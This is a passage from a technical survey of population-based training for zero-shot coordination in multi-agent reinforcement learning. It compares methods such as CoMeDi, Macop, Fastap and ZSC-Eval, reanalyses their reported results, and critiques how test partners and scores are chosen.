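Sarkar and colleagues tested several values of β in a game with two players on a line of five spaces. In each of two turns, both players move one or two spaces, and they score best by landing together. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. The table shows the second team's results, with cross-play measured against the first team.

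| β | Self-play return | Cross-play return | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Perfect cross-play games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the team had the lowest cross-play return but sometimes got it by stepping off the line. At β = 0.5, it played perfectly with itself and never stepped off the line. At β = 1, it became more compatible with the first team, which reduced the diversity that CoMeDi was meant to create.

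Mixed-play also fails if players can repeat a handshake without losing reward. Suppose a team's members wave before every round and refuse to choose a door unless their partner waves too. When mixed-play returns control to the team, both members wave again and earn the full reward. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest removing unnecessary signals or penalizing their use.

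### A test with human partners

Sarkar and colleagues tested four Overcooked agents with 25 paid participants recruited online. One agent trained by self-play. The other three each trained with a population of eight teams, produced by ADAP, CoMeDi without mixed-play (β = 0) or full CoMeDi (β = 1). In each of two kitchens, participants played two games alone and then two 40-second games with each agent, in random order. The table shows the average score with each agent.

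| Training partners | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

CoMeDi scored significantly higher than each of the other agents in both kitchens (p < 0.001 in the ring). In the ring, where players easily block each other, minimising cross-play alone gave only a small gain over ADAP, and mixed-play gave a much larger one. In Cramped Room, minimising cross-play accounted for more of the improvement.

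In the ring, CoMeDi also beat the average of 3.25 that people scored with an expert human (p = 0.045). This is weaker evidence of human-level cooperation than the headline suggests, because the comparison used only one expert and a separate group of eight people, who played with the expert in person.

The populations also differed in skill. In the ring, CoMeDi's teams averaged 4.92 to 5.99 in self-play, compared with 2.75 to 4.56 without mixed-play and 0 to 4.97 for ADAP. The final agents learned partly by imitating these teams, so CoMeDi's advantage could come from better examples as well as more useful conventions.

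Sarkar and colleagues also estimated which of CoMeDi's eight conventions each participant's games in the ring most resembled. The first convention, which came from ordinary self-play, was the closest match for 20 of the 25 people. The eighth was closest for three people and the third for two. No one followed a single convention throughout, so knowing several may still have helped, but five of the eight were nobody's closest match.

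### The cost of playing with strangers

Soft-value diversity needs only the teams' Q-values in shared situations. Methods based on cross-play have to run episodes that mix members of different teams. They often need many episodes per pair of teams, because the return of a single episode can depend heavily on chance.

| Method | Extra play during training | Pairings for eight teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
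| Soft-value diversity | None | 0 |
| Macop | Each team with the learning agent | 8 |
| LIPO | Each pair of teams | 28, or 56 if roles matter |
| BRDiv and L-BRDiv | Each teammate with the best responses to the others | 56 |
| CoMeDi | Each new team with all earlier teams, plus mixed-play | 28 over the whole run, or 56 if roles matter |

The number of pairs of teams grows with the square of the population size. CoMeDi's implementation also trains a separate critic for each ordered pair, or 56 extra networks for eight teams. This is manageable in small environments. Sarkar and colleagues' Overcooked training took about three hours per configuration on one graphics card. Researchers still use these methods. For example, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) generated partners with BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*.

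A compromise that takes less computation is to train with soft-value diversity and measure cross-play only once, at the end. For eight teams, 28 pairings would be enough to find duplicates, or 56 if roles matter. Researchers could then remove the duplicates, but they would need to run more training to find any conventions the population had missed.

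## How does a learning agent train with the population?

The simplest method trains the learning agent with one frozen team per episode, drawn at random. Yuan and colleagues used this method for their baselines, training the agent for a million time steps with six frozen teams. This produces a single policy that is a best response to the population as a whole.

### Why the agent must identify its partner

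Suppose the population contains one left team and one right team, and the two-door game lasts a single round. A learning agent that chooses left with probability p earns p on average with the left team and 1 − p with the right team. Its average over both is

½ p + ½ (1 − p) = ½

whatever the value of p. Longer training can't improve on this, because the agent doesn't know which team it has met. If three teams out of four chose left, it could earn 0.75 in training by always choosing left, but it would then earn nothing with a stranger who chose right.

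In the ten-round game, the copying agent averages 9.5 with the two teams, while an agent that ignores its partner averages 5. A network with memory could therefore learn to copy under the simple method. But *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis et al., 2026) argues that training often stops at a fixed compromise. A compromise is easier to find than a way to adapt, which requires several strategies and a memory of what the partner has done.

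The paper illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, one agent, Alice, sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and the other, Bob, guesses the number. A correct guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores −1. Either agent can bail out for a score of 0, and Bob sees the true number after each round.

Each Alice has its own code. If all 24 one-to-one codes are equally likely, a Bob that ignores the history loses 0.5 per guess on average, so its best policy is to bail out every time and earn nothing. A Bob that remembers what each signal meant can earn about 13, because it can work out the fourth signal after seeing the meaning of three. But until Bob both remembers the signals and acts on them, it earns more by bailing out than by guessing.

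With few Alices in the training pool, a single best response did about as well as Ni and colleagues' method, which chooses between specialists. As the pool grew, the single best response fell behind. An agent that doesn't learn to tell the members of a population apart can therefore miss some of the benefit of greater diversity.

### Probing a new team first

CSP, the method of Ding and colleagues, identifies the team before choosing how to play with it. Wang and colleagues describe how it handles a new team:

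1. It takes a limited number of episodes collected with the team.
2. A probing module represents the team's behaviour and classifies the team.
3. A meta-policy, which contains one sub-policy for each coordination scheme, or convention, plays with the most suitable sub-policy.

In the one-round door game, one probing episode would be enough. The agent would earn 0.5 on average in that episode and 1 in every later one.

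In Wang and colleagues' comparison on a StarCraft map, their own method won 76 per cent of battles, CSP won 58 per cent, and two others won 41 and 29 per cent. This is weak evidence about probing itself, because the agents had trained on other maps and CSP was not designed for a change of map. A probing module doesn't guarantee good coordination, however: in a game that rewards only coordination, CSP scored 0.18, while RPM, which simply trains with stored policies of different skill levels, scored 0.66.

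What the agent learns from probing also depends on its own actions. If it can see only part of a kitchen, for example, it may have to go and see what its partner is cooking. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (2024) therefore adds a training reward for identifying the partner from their interaction history. In a version of Overcooked with limited vision, the agent succeeded 55 per cent of the time with this reward and 17 per cent without it.

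### One output head for each convention

Macop also produces specialists, but adds them one at a time as new teams appear. The learning agent's network has a shared backbone, which processes the history, and several output heads. Each head is a small network that turns the backbone's output into Q-values, so different heads can give the highest value to different actions in the same situation.

For each new team, Macop adds a head and trains it together with the backbone, while the old heads stay fixed. Changes to the backbone can still make the old heads perform worse, because they depend on its output. So Macop saves a copy of the backbone after each head and penalises the average distance between the current parameters and these copies. Freezing the backbone after the first head would also protect the old heads, but the backbone might then miss features that matter only with later teams.

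After this training, Macop tests every head with the new team. It keeps the new head if

(R_new − R_old) / R_old ≥ λ

where R_new is the new head's average return and R_old is the average return of the best existing head. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 0, so the new head only has to match the best old one.

In the predator-prey run with three prey, one head learned to work with the three teams that caught the first prey, and another learned to work with the team that caught the second. When a later team learned to catch the third prey, Macop kept a new head for that team. The run ended with 28 teams and only 10 heads.

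Ten heads still seem a lot for three prey. Some may reflect different ways of cornering the same prey, but Macop may have kept others by luck. If a new head and m old heads are equally good, the new one has a 1 in m + 1 chance of having the highest measured average, in which case Macop keeps it. In the two-door game, a head for a second left team would tie exactly with the head for the first, so Macop would keep a duplicate.

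The formula also requires positive returns. If the best old head averages −10 and the new one averages −5, the left-hand side is −0.5, so Macop discards the new head even though it is better.

To decide when to stop, Macop trains another population to be incompatible with the learning agent. It then divides the agent's lowest return with any of these teams by the teams' average self-play return. Training ends if the ratio is at least 0.5, on the reasoning that if even these teams work reasonably well with the agent, few important conventions can be missing.

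This test is lenient. In the one-round door game, an agent that tosses a coin earns 0.5 with every left or right team, so it passes without having learned either convention. The ratio can also be high because training failed to find an incompatible team that does exist. In the predator-prey run, the ratio exceeded 0.5 in the second iteration, and training continued only because Yuan and colleagues require at least four iterations. It stopped after the seventh. They report that a higher threshold is hard to reach and may make the agent overfit to particular teams.

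When the agent meets an unknown team, Macop tries its heads in trial episodes and then uses the one with the highest average return. In the foraging game with food in four corners, picking a head at random instead roughly halved the agent's return.

Redundant heads make it harder to pick the best head. Suppose the best head succeeds in 90 per cent of episodes and every other head in 50 per cent. If Macop tried each head once and broke ties at random, it would pick the best of two heads 70 per cent of the time, but the best of ten only 18 per cent of the time.

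The agent has to identify which team it is playing with from trial returns alone, because each head trains with only one team, which gives it no incentive to learn to copy its partner. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a future version could recognise the team from its behaviour instead.

### Partners that change during an episode

Several of the same researchers had already built a method that does this, called Fastap. *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for situations in which teammates may change mid-episode.

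Fastap first groups similar teams with a Chinese restaurant process. In this statistical model, each new customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people sitting there, or starts a new one. Here the customers are teams and the tables are clusters. For the k-th team,

P(join cluster m) = nₘ / (k − 1 + α)

P(start a new cluster) = α / (k − 1 + α)

where nₘ is the number of teams already in cluster m, and a larger α makes new clusters more likely. Researchers don't have to choose the number of clusters in advance.

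Fastap multiplies each of these probabilities by a measure of how well the cluster predicts the new team's actions. One network summarises a team's recorded play as a vector, and another uses the vector to predict what the team does in each state. Fastap then assigns the new team to the cluster with the highest product.

For example, suppose two left teams share a cluster, a third team chooses right, and α is 0.5, the value that Zhang and colleagues use for foraging. The probabilities are 0.8 for joining the left cluster and 0.2 for starting a new one. If the observed choice has a probability of 0.1 under the left cluster and 0.9 under a new one, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the team gets its own cluster. With 20 left teams, the products would be 0.098 and 0.022, and the team would join the left cluster. If it were observed choosing the right door a second time, it would get its own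 cluster instead.

Because the clusters depend on behaviour, Fastap could separate two left teams that wave differently. Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem in foraging by measuring cross-play. Some of their eight original teams worked well together, but teams from different clusters did badly together. In this task, the clusters seem to correspond to incompatible conventions.

The learning agents then train with teams from these clusters. One network takes the full state and everyone's actions as input and is trained to produce a "context" vector that settles quickly within an episode and differs between clusters. At test time, an agent has only its own observations and actions, so it also has a local network trained to approximate the context from these. The agent's Q-network takes this local context as input, which lets the agent change its actions as soon as the context changes.

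During training, the team stays the same for the whole episode, but in the tests Zhang and colleagues replaced teammates every few steps. The table shows average returns in foraging, where an episode lasts at most 25 steps. The version without clustering treats every team as a separate cluster, and QMIX has no extra way to recognise teammates.

| Time between changes | Fastap | Fastap without clustering | QMIX |
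| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No changes | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.569 |
| 5 to 8 steps | 0.562 | 0.400 | 0.306 |
| 3 steps | 0.384 | 0.246 | 0.222 |

Clustering made a much larger difference when teammates changed every 5 to 8 steps than when they stayed the same. The results for changes every 3 steps are less reliable, because Fastap's return had a standard deviation of 0.272.

An agent that keeps adding up evidence can be slow to notice that its partners have changed. Suppose partners choose their team's door 95 per cent of the time. Each left choice then multiplies the odds of a left team by 19, so five in a row raise the odds from even to about 2.5 million to one. If a right team takes over, the agent needs to see five right choices to return to even odds.

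Mirsky and colleagues describe a remedy in which the agent's beliefs drift back towards their starting values. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* instead clears the agent's history when its rewards suggest that the partner has changed. When the partner changed after five of ten episodes, this approach succeeded 44 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when the partner stayed the same.

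### Choosing a specialist during play

Ni and colleagues train several specialists and choose between them during an episode. They group partners by compatibility, using the similarity score

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

which divides the returns of the mixed pairs by the self-play returns. A left and a right team score 0. Two left teams score 1 even if they wave differently, so this method would not separate them. A clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups, which was three in one Overcooked kitchen. Each group then gets its own best response, which trains with randomly chosen partners from that group.

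The method chooses a specialist by "theory of mind", a term from psychology for inferring what others believe and intend. Here, neural networks predict only which of 44 high-level actions the partner intends, such as picking up an onion from a pile. One network for each group learns only from that group's play, and a global network learns from all groups. During a game, the method adds up the differences between each group network's predictions and the global network's. It then uses the specialist for the group with the smallest total.

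In the ten-round door game, the network for the left group would always predict left, and the network for the right group would always predict right. The global network would start by giving each door a 50 per cent chance and then predict whichever door the partner had chosen. This prediction would match that of one group's network, so the method would use that group's specialist. Since the method picks its first specialist at random, it would average 9.5, like the copying agent.

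In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues' method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. Performance fell when they removed either the clustering or the selection step. When they increased the training pool in Counter Circuit from 5 to 75 partners, their method improved more than the single best response did.

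Average scores were similar when the networks predicted the game's six basic actions instead of the 44 intentions, although the intentions worked somewhat better. Ni and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen list of intentions could make different strategies look the same.

### What the agent needs at test time

| Method | What it needs with a new partner | How it adapts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single best response without memory | Nothing | It doesn't |
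| Single best response with memory | History of the current episode | Any way it has learned in training |
| CSP | A few episodes collected beforehand | Classifies the team and selects a sub-policy |
| Macop | Trial episodes with its heads | Selects the head with the highest return |
| Fastap | Each agent's own history in the current episode | Updates its context at every step |
| Ni and colleagues' method | History of the current episode | Selects the specialist for the closest group |

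Mirsky and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as allowing no adaptation during the interaction. Only the agent without memory meets that description. Ni and colleagues use the term in its looser sense.

Whether trial episodes are worthwhile depends on how long the partnership lasts. In the ten-round door game, Macop with a left head and a right head would earn 10 in one trial, 0 in the other and 10 in every later episode. The copying agent averages 9.5 per episode from the start, so Macop's total would take 20 episodes to catch up.

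But the agent may learn its partner's convention too late in the current episode. In the 50-step game where teams wave the same way and then choose different doors, the agent can't tell which door its partner will choose before it makes its own choice, so it earns 0.5 on average. After a single trial episode, it would know which door to choose.

Some methods combine the two kinds of evidence or shorten the trial. *CooT* (2025) adapts to a new partner using earlier episodes with that partner, and its returns in five Overcooked kitchens rose over the first 15 episodes. *ReCollab* (2025) probes within an episode by playing the best response to a default partner for the first 20 steps. It then predicts the actual partner's type and switches to the best response to that type.

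The population also affects how well an agent learns to identify partners. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind* that a population that helps the agent learn to model its partners is more useful in Overcooked than one that is only diverse in behaviour.

Soft-value diversity could help with this, because the JSD measures how much one action reveals about which team is playing. But the training term doesn't favour differences that appear early enough for the agent to use. If every left team in the population waved early in the episode and no right team did, the agent could use this otherwise meaningless gesture to choose the correct door without any trial episodes. But it would fail with a stranger who waved and chose right.

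## Can generated teams serve as fair test partners?

Generated teams can be fair test partners, but not if they are too similar to the teams the agent trained with. An agent that has learned that waving means "left" would pass a test if the test teams came from the same training method and also waved to mean "left".

Test partners should also be competent. No agent can do well with a partner that acts at random, so a low score with such a partner is weak evidence about the agent. And the partners should require different responses from the agent. If nine out of ten test teams choose left, an agent that always chooses left scores 0.9, even if the nine teams differ in superficial ways.

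The task also has to allow different responses. In *ZSC-Eval*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that two common Overcooked kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, hardly separated good methods from bad ones. Even agents trained only by self-play did well there.

### When the test resembles the training

Suppose the door game has a third, middle door that pays 0.8, while left and right still pay 1. With a diversity weight of 0.1, a middle team adds too little diversity to make up for its lower reward, so assume that soft-value diversity produces only left and right teams. A learning agent trains with them and learns one response for each door. If researchers train six test teams by the same method with new seeds, the agent works with all six. Because none of these teams chooses the middle door, researchers can't tell from the test that the agent fails with partners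 who do.

Pooling teams from several methods helps. Suppose a second method produces two teams for each door. The agent works with four of these six teams (67 per cent) and with ten of the combined twelve (83 per cent). The pool shows the gap but understates it, because half the teams come from the agent's own method. If that method supplied 18 teams instead of six, the combined figure would rise to 92 per cent. Yuan and colleagues pooled the teams of all the methods they compared, so each agent also met its own training teams. One Macop run produced 28 teams, while the other populations had six each.

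Leaving out each agent's own teams can also give different scores to two agents that play identically. Suppose an agent trained by the second method also learned only left and right. It would be tested on the first method's teams and work with all of them, while the first agent would work with 67 per cent of the second method's teams.

Agents can score much higher with familiar partners than with unfamiliar ones. Lucas and Allen tested 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, whose separate runs converge on the same policy, averaged 24.2 points with each other but 5.2 with agents from other algorithms. In an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen said that same-algorithm tests can "artificially boost the apparent performance of some algorithms".

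The choice of partner pool also changed the ranking. Lucas and Allen compared Any-Play with Other-Play, which relabels interchangeable features such as Hanabi's colours during training. They added each to the same Hanabi method and tested the results with all the other algorithms. Other-Play scored 12.2 and Any-Play 10.3. When the partners came from only the three algorithms not designed for play with strangers, Any-Play scored 6.4 and Other-Play 5.8.

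Partners trained from new seeds may still be an adequate test of whether one algorithm's agents can work together. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) trained Other-Play agents with 22 versions of the code, which differed in details such as the learning-rate schedule and the number of network layers. They dropped 11 versions with poor self-play scores. Agents from the other 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, so partners trained with different code were about as easy to work with as partners trained from a different seed.

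But Other-Play is meant to make separate runs agree, while soft-value diversity is meant to make teams differ. Wolski and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for Q-learning. Their test also can't detect a convention that every version of an algorithm misses, such as the middle door.

### How ZSC-Eval chooses partners

ZSC-Eval creates test partners by giving them private preferences:

1. List events that can happen in the task, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and draw a weight for each. In Overcooked, at most three events have a non-zero weight.
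2. Train two agents together. The candidate partner receives the task reward plus the weighted events, and the other agent receives only the task reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response to the candidate.
3. Discard candidates that can't complete a delivery even with their best response.
4. Select a set of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible.
5. Add an earlier checkpoint of each selected partner, from when the pair earned about half its final return.

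Keeping the task reward in step 2 discourages sabotage. In Overcooked, the procedure generated up to 194 candidates and selected up to 30 partners.

Step 4 uses Best-Response Diversity (BR-Div), which differs from Rahman and colleagues' BRDiv in comparing event counts instead of returns. For each partner i, a vector θᵢ lists how often each event occurs, on average, in the play of its best response. Then

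BR-Div = det(K), where Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

Suppose one best response fetches four onions and no plates, and another fetches four plates and no onions. Their vectors are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and BR-Div is 16 · 16 − 0 · 0 = 256. If both fetch four onions and no plates, BR-Div is 16 · 16 − 16 · 16 = 0. It is also 0 if the second fetches only two onions, so a slower version of the same response adds no diversity. ZSC-Eval samples many sets of partners, favouring those with a high determinant, and keeps the best set.

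Two partners that wave differently but need the same response would also score zero, whereas a measure of the partners' own behaviour might keep both. But event counts don't record where or when something happens. If one best response passes five soups over the left counter and another passes five over the right, their counts could be identical even though their partners are incompatible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the events need careful design and are hard to list in full. The determinant is also always zero when there are more partners than event types, so it can't rank sets that large.

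### Scoring relative to the best response

A raw return depends on the partner's skill as well as the agent's. Best-Response Proximity (BR-Prox) therefore divides the agent's return by that of the partner's best response:

BR-Prox(agent, partner) = J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner)

Suppose a test has one expert and one novice partner, and the return is the number of soups delivered.

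| | With the expert | With the novice | Average return | Average BR-Prox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best response to each partner | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Agent A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Agent B | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 0.75 |

Agent A has the higher raw average, although it can't work with the novice at all. Agent B does as well with the novice as any agent could, but those two soups add little to the average compared with the ten possible with the expert. BR-Prox gives both partners equal weight, which suits a test of how widely an agent can cooperate. Agent A would still be the better choice if the goal were to make the most soups.

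BR-Prox also showed that existing methods did relatively worse with the more skilled half of the test partners. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training populations contained too few different experts.

ZSC-Eval combines the scores using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters. I think this is a poor choice for finding missing conventions. If an agent earns the best possible return with 16 of 20 partners and nothing with the other four, its ordinary mean is 0.8 but its interquartile mean is 1. The interquartile range, which Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting, would not show the four failures either.

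### Do the rankings match those from human players?

Wang and colleagues compared ZSC-Eval with results from 145 people, who each played 14 games of about a minute in two Overcooked kitchens. The table shows how closely three types of test partner reproduced the human ranking of five training methods. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
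| --- | --- | --- |
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Agents trained to imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval matched people best overall, though it tied with the imitation agents in the ring. Five methods and two kitchens are a small sample, and one of the methods, plain self-play, came last in every ranking. Excluding that method lowers the correlation for the self-play partners in Counter Circuit from 0.10 to −0.80.

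Of the remaining four methods, COLE ranked first and hidden-utility self-play last with these partners, while the reverse was true with people. COLE builds a population in stages and gives more weight to partners with which its agents cooperate poorly. *JaxAHT* found that COLE did best with ordinary self-play partners, and suggests that COLE's training population closely resembles them. COLE may therefore rank high because its training partners are similar to the test partners.

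ZSC-Eval's test partners resemble some of the partners that hidden-utility self-play trains with. That method ranked first in 48 per cent of the benchmark's Overcooked comparisons, more often than any other method. Some of its success may come from this similarity, although people also ranked it first in the Counter Circuit layout.

### How JaxAHT checks its teammates

The JaxAHT library, from September 2026, draws its test teammates from several sources. Some follow hand-written rules, such as always collecting food in a fixed order. Others come from self-play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi, or from records of human play. For foraging, the researchers collected 1,299 games from 180 people.

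To check quality, the researchers train a best response to each teammate and then pair every teammate with every best response. They use the highest return each teammate achieves as an estimate of the best possible return with that teammate. For some hand-written foraging teammates, they can program the best partner and know the exact value.

The same table of returns also measures diversity. If the teammates need different responses, returns should be high when each plays with its own best response and lower otherwise. This was generally true, but some teammates also did well with each other's best responses, especially if they came from the same training method.

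Brittle best responses can distort this table. Suppose two teammates both choose left and differ only in how long they pause first. Each best response was trained with only one of them and may fail when the pause is unfamiliar, which would make the teammates look incompatible in the table. If the network that JaxAHT trains to recognise pairs from their trajectories can't tell them apart, brittleness is the more likely explanation.

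This check can't rule out brittleness completely. If the two left teammates also waved differently, the network could easily tell them apart, and they would pass both checks despite sharing a convention. A further test would train one agent with both teammates. In the one-round door game, that agent could earn the full reward by always choosing left, whereas with a left and a right teammate it would average only half.

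The estimated best returns can also be too low. Some agents in JaxAHT's benchmark did better with a teammate than the best response trained for that teammate. *JaxAHT* attributes this to the agents' practice with many partners, since a single difficult teammate can be hard to learn from. If the true best return is 10 but the estimate is 5, an agent that earns 5 gets a perfect relative score instead of 0.5. *JaxAHT* raised the estimates to the highest returns seen in the benchmark. This reduces the error, but a better agent tested later could raise the estimates again and lower the earlier agents' relative scores.

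JaxAHT keeps the teammates used for tuning separate from those used in training and in the final test. But the final test includes teammates from BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi, three of the methods it compares. JaxAHT reports these methods' scores by type of teammate, which helps to show whether familiar partners raise a method's average.

### A checklist for soft-value diversity

For a test that uses teams made by soft-value diversity, I would suggest the following:

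1. Train the test teams separately from the training teams, and add partners from a source that none of the compared agents trained with, such as hand-written rules.
2. Set a minimum self-play return before testing any agent, and remove teams that fall below it. Include less skilled partners deliberately, and report them separately.
3. Measure cross-play between the test teams instead of relying on their JSD. In the four-corner foraging game, Yuan and colleagues' teams trained on return and JSD alone were almost fully compatible with each other.
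4. Group teams that need the same response, and give each group equal weight, so that duplicates don't dominate the score.
5. Pair the test teams with the training teams to find out which conventions are new to the agent, and report familiar and unfamiliar ones separately.
6. Divide each return by the best return known for that partner, and use the same reference value for every agent.
7. Report the score for each group, including the lowest, as well as the average.
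8. Tune the temperature, diversity weight and other settings on a separate set of teams.
9. Allow every agent the same number of trial episodes with a new partner, and include those episodes in the score if they would have a cost in real use.

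## Does a more diverse population make a better partner?

A more diverse population sometimes produces a better partner, but coordination doesn't improve steadily as diversity increases. In experiments from 2023, soft-value diversity gave better average results than random seeds alone. In an experiment from 2026, the most diverse of five Overcooked populations produced the worst partner.

### The closest test of soft-value diversity

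In the 2023 experiments, Yuan and colleagues used soft-value diversity alone, with six teams, as a baseline for Macop. They call this baseline "TrajeDi" for convenience, although they say it also matches the work of Ding and colleagues. The label is misleading because the original TrajeDi, by Lupu and colleagues, compares the probabilities of whole trajectories. The scores reported under that name are therefore evidence about soft-value diversity, not the original method.

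The experiments covered eight scenarios, two each from foraging, predator-prey, cooperative navigation and StarCraft, with five random seeds per method. In the test, each learning agent played 32 episodes with every team from every method.

The table shows average returns relative to "finetuning", in which an agent trains with Macop's teams one after another and updates all its weights each time. This is a weak baseline because the agent forgets how to play with earlier teams. In a separate test on four-corner foraging, its return with those teams fell by 0.34 on average as it learned to play with new ones, compared with 0.01 for Macop.

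| Scenario | Random seeds only | Soft-value diversity | LIPO | Macop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging, one food item | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| Foraging, four corners | 1.33 | 1.34 | 1.53 | 1.64 |
| Predator-prey, three prey | 1.17 | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Predator-prey, five prey | 1.34 | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.14 |
| Navigation, two landmarks | 0.90 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.66 |
| Navigation, three landmarks | 1.41 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
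| StarCraft, two enemy groups | 0.97 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.26 |
| StarCraft, six separate enemies | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| Reported average gain | 25.82% | 42.26% | 36.27% | 60.44% |

Yuan and colleagues' version of Fictitious Co-Play, in the first column, leaves out the early checkpoints that helped the original so much. Their LIPO is also simplified, and penalises cross-play between randomly chosen pairs of teams. The eight scores for Fictitious Co-Play give an average gain of 22.8 per cent, not the published 25.82, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong.

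The first two columns give the cleanest comparison because the methods differ only in the JSD term. They use the same number of teams, training time and kind of learning agent. The average return was 13 to 16 per cent higher with the term, depending on which figure for random seeds is right. About nine-tenths of the difference came from four scenarios: both versions of predator-prey, navigation with two landmarks, and StarCraft with two enemy groups.

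These scores varied widely between runs. With three prey, random seeds scored 1.17 with a standard deviation of 0.85. Yuan and colleagues found no significant differences among soft-value diversity, LIPO and random seeds.

In four-corner foraging, the JSD term made almost no difference, probably because it did not produce incompatible conventions. When Yuan and colleagues mixed members of different soft-value teams, the cross-play returns were nearly the same as in self-play, whereas Macop's teams did noticeably worse when mixed. The soft-value teams must therefore either have preferred the same corner or learned to follow their partners.

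Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of soft-value teams from 1 to 15, in this scenario and in navigation with two landmarks. The learning agent improved at first, but its results levelled off well below Macop's. If the term keeps producing teams with the same few conventions, adding more teams helps little.

### What else Macop changed

Macop's lead over soft-value diversity may come partly from its learning agent, not just its teams. The agent has several output heads and uses trial episodes to choose one for each new partner, while the baselines have a single network and no trial episodes.

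In one control experiment, an agent with a single head trained with Macop's own teams and gained an average of 8.92 per cent over finetuning. In another, an agent that kept all the heads but chose among them at random did slightly worse than finetuning (−0.25 per cent). Both results are far below the 42.26 per cent gain of an ordinary agent trained with six soft-value teams. However, the single-head agent met Macop's teams one after another and could forget the earlier ones, while the ordinary agent met its six teams in random order throughout training.

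A fairer test would train one network on all of Macop's teams in random order, or give Macop's heads and trial episodes to an agent that trains with soft-value teams. Yuan and colleagues report neither experiment.

Macop also trained for more time steps than the baselines. At the published settings, its predator-prey run with 28 teams needed about 3.5 million time steps to train the teams and 4.2 million to train the learning agent, while the baselines used one million for each. If the test pool combined one such run with six teams from each of the other three methods, 28 of its 46 teams (61 per cent) would come from Macop.

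The ablations avoid some of these problems because they keep Macop's learning agent and remove only parts of the objective. Yuan and colleagues tested them on navigation with two landmarks and StarCraft with two enemy groups. Removing either the JSD term or the incompatibility term lowered the return, and removing both lowered it substantially. This is the best evidence that the JSD term contributes separately from the incompatibility term. But the largest loss came from removing the penalty that stops the agent's shared backbone from changing too much, which is unrelated to the teams' diversity.

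### When the most diverse population does worst

Hedayatian and colleagues expected a more diverse population to improve coordination in Overcooked. They built one with quality-diversity search, which divides possible behaviours into a grid and looks for the best solution in each cell. Their grid had 1,000 cells, with ten intervals on each of three axes: the number of onions an agent picks up, the number of dishes it picks up, and the number of ingredients it puts in the pot. The search started from a trained agent, varied the last layer of its network, and evaluated 25,000 candidate teams.

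They then trained one learning agent with this population and one with each of four existing populations, using three seeds in each of six kitchens. They tested the agents with partners from ZSC-Eval. In the table, skill variance is the variance of the teams' returns, and sub-task diversity measures how much counts of events such as onion pick-ups vary across teams.

| Population | Skill variance | Sub-task diversity | Loss after a change of partner | Coordination with strangers |
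| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| MEP | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The quality-diversity population had the highest sub-task diversity and the worst coordination score. Hedayatian and colleagues attribute this to how well each learning agent models its partners. They replaced the agent's training partner halfway through an episode and measured how much the return fell. A large fall suggests that the agent had adapted to the first partner. With the quality-diversity population, the return rose by 8.55 on average, so the agent had probably learned to play the same way with every partner.

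Across the five populations, coordination had a rank correlation of −0.4 with sub-task diversity, 0.3 with skill variance and 0.7 with the loss after a change of partner. Five populations are too few to put much weight on these figures, because unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12 per cent of the time. Without the quality-diversity population, the correlation with sub-task diversity rises to 0.2 and the correlation with the loss after a change of partner falls to 0.4.

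The search was designed to spread teams across event counts, and the diversity measure rewarded the same spread, so the search's high score is partly built in. Teams with different counts may still need the same kind of partner, for example if one picks up seven onions and the other four. The populations also differed in size, with up to 1,000 teams in the grid and 36 agents in each of the others. Over 50 million training steps, the learning agent would spend about 50,000 steps with each team in a full grid, compared with about 1.4 million with each partner in the smaller populations.

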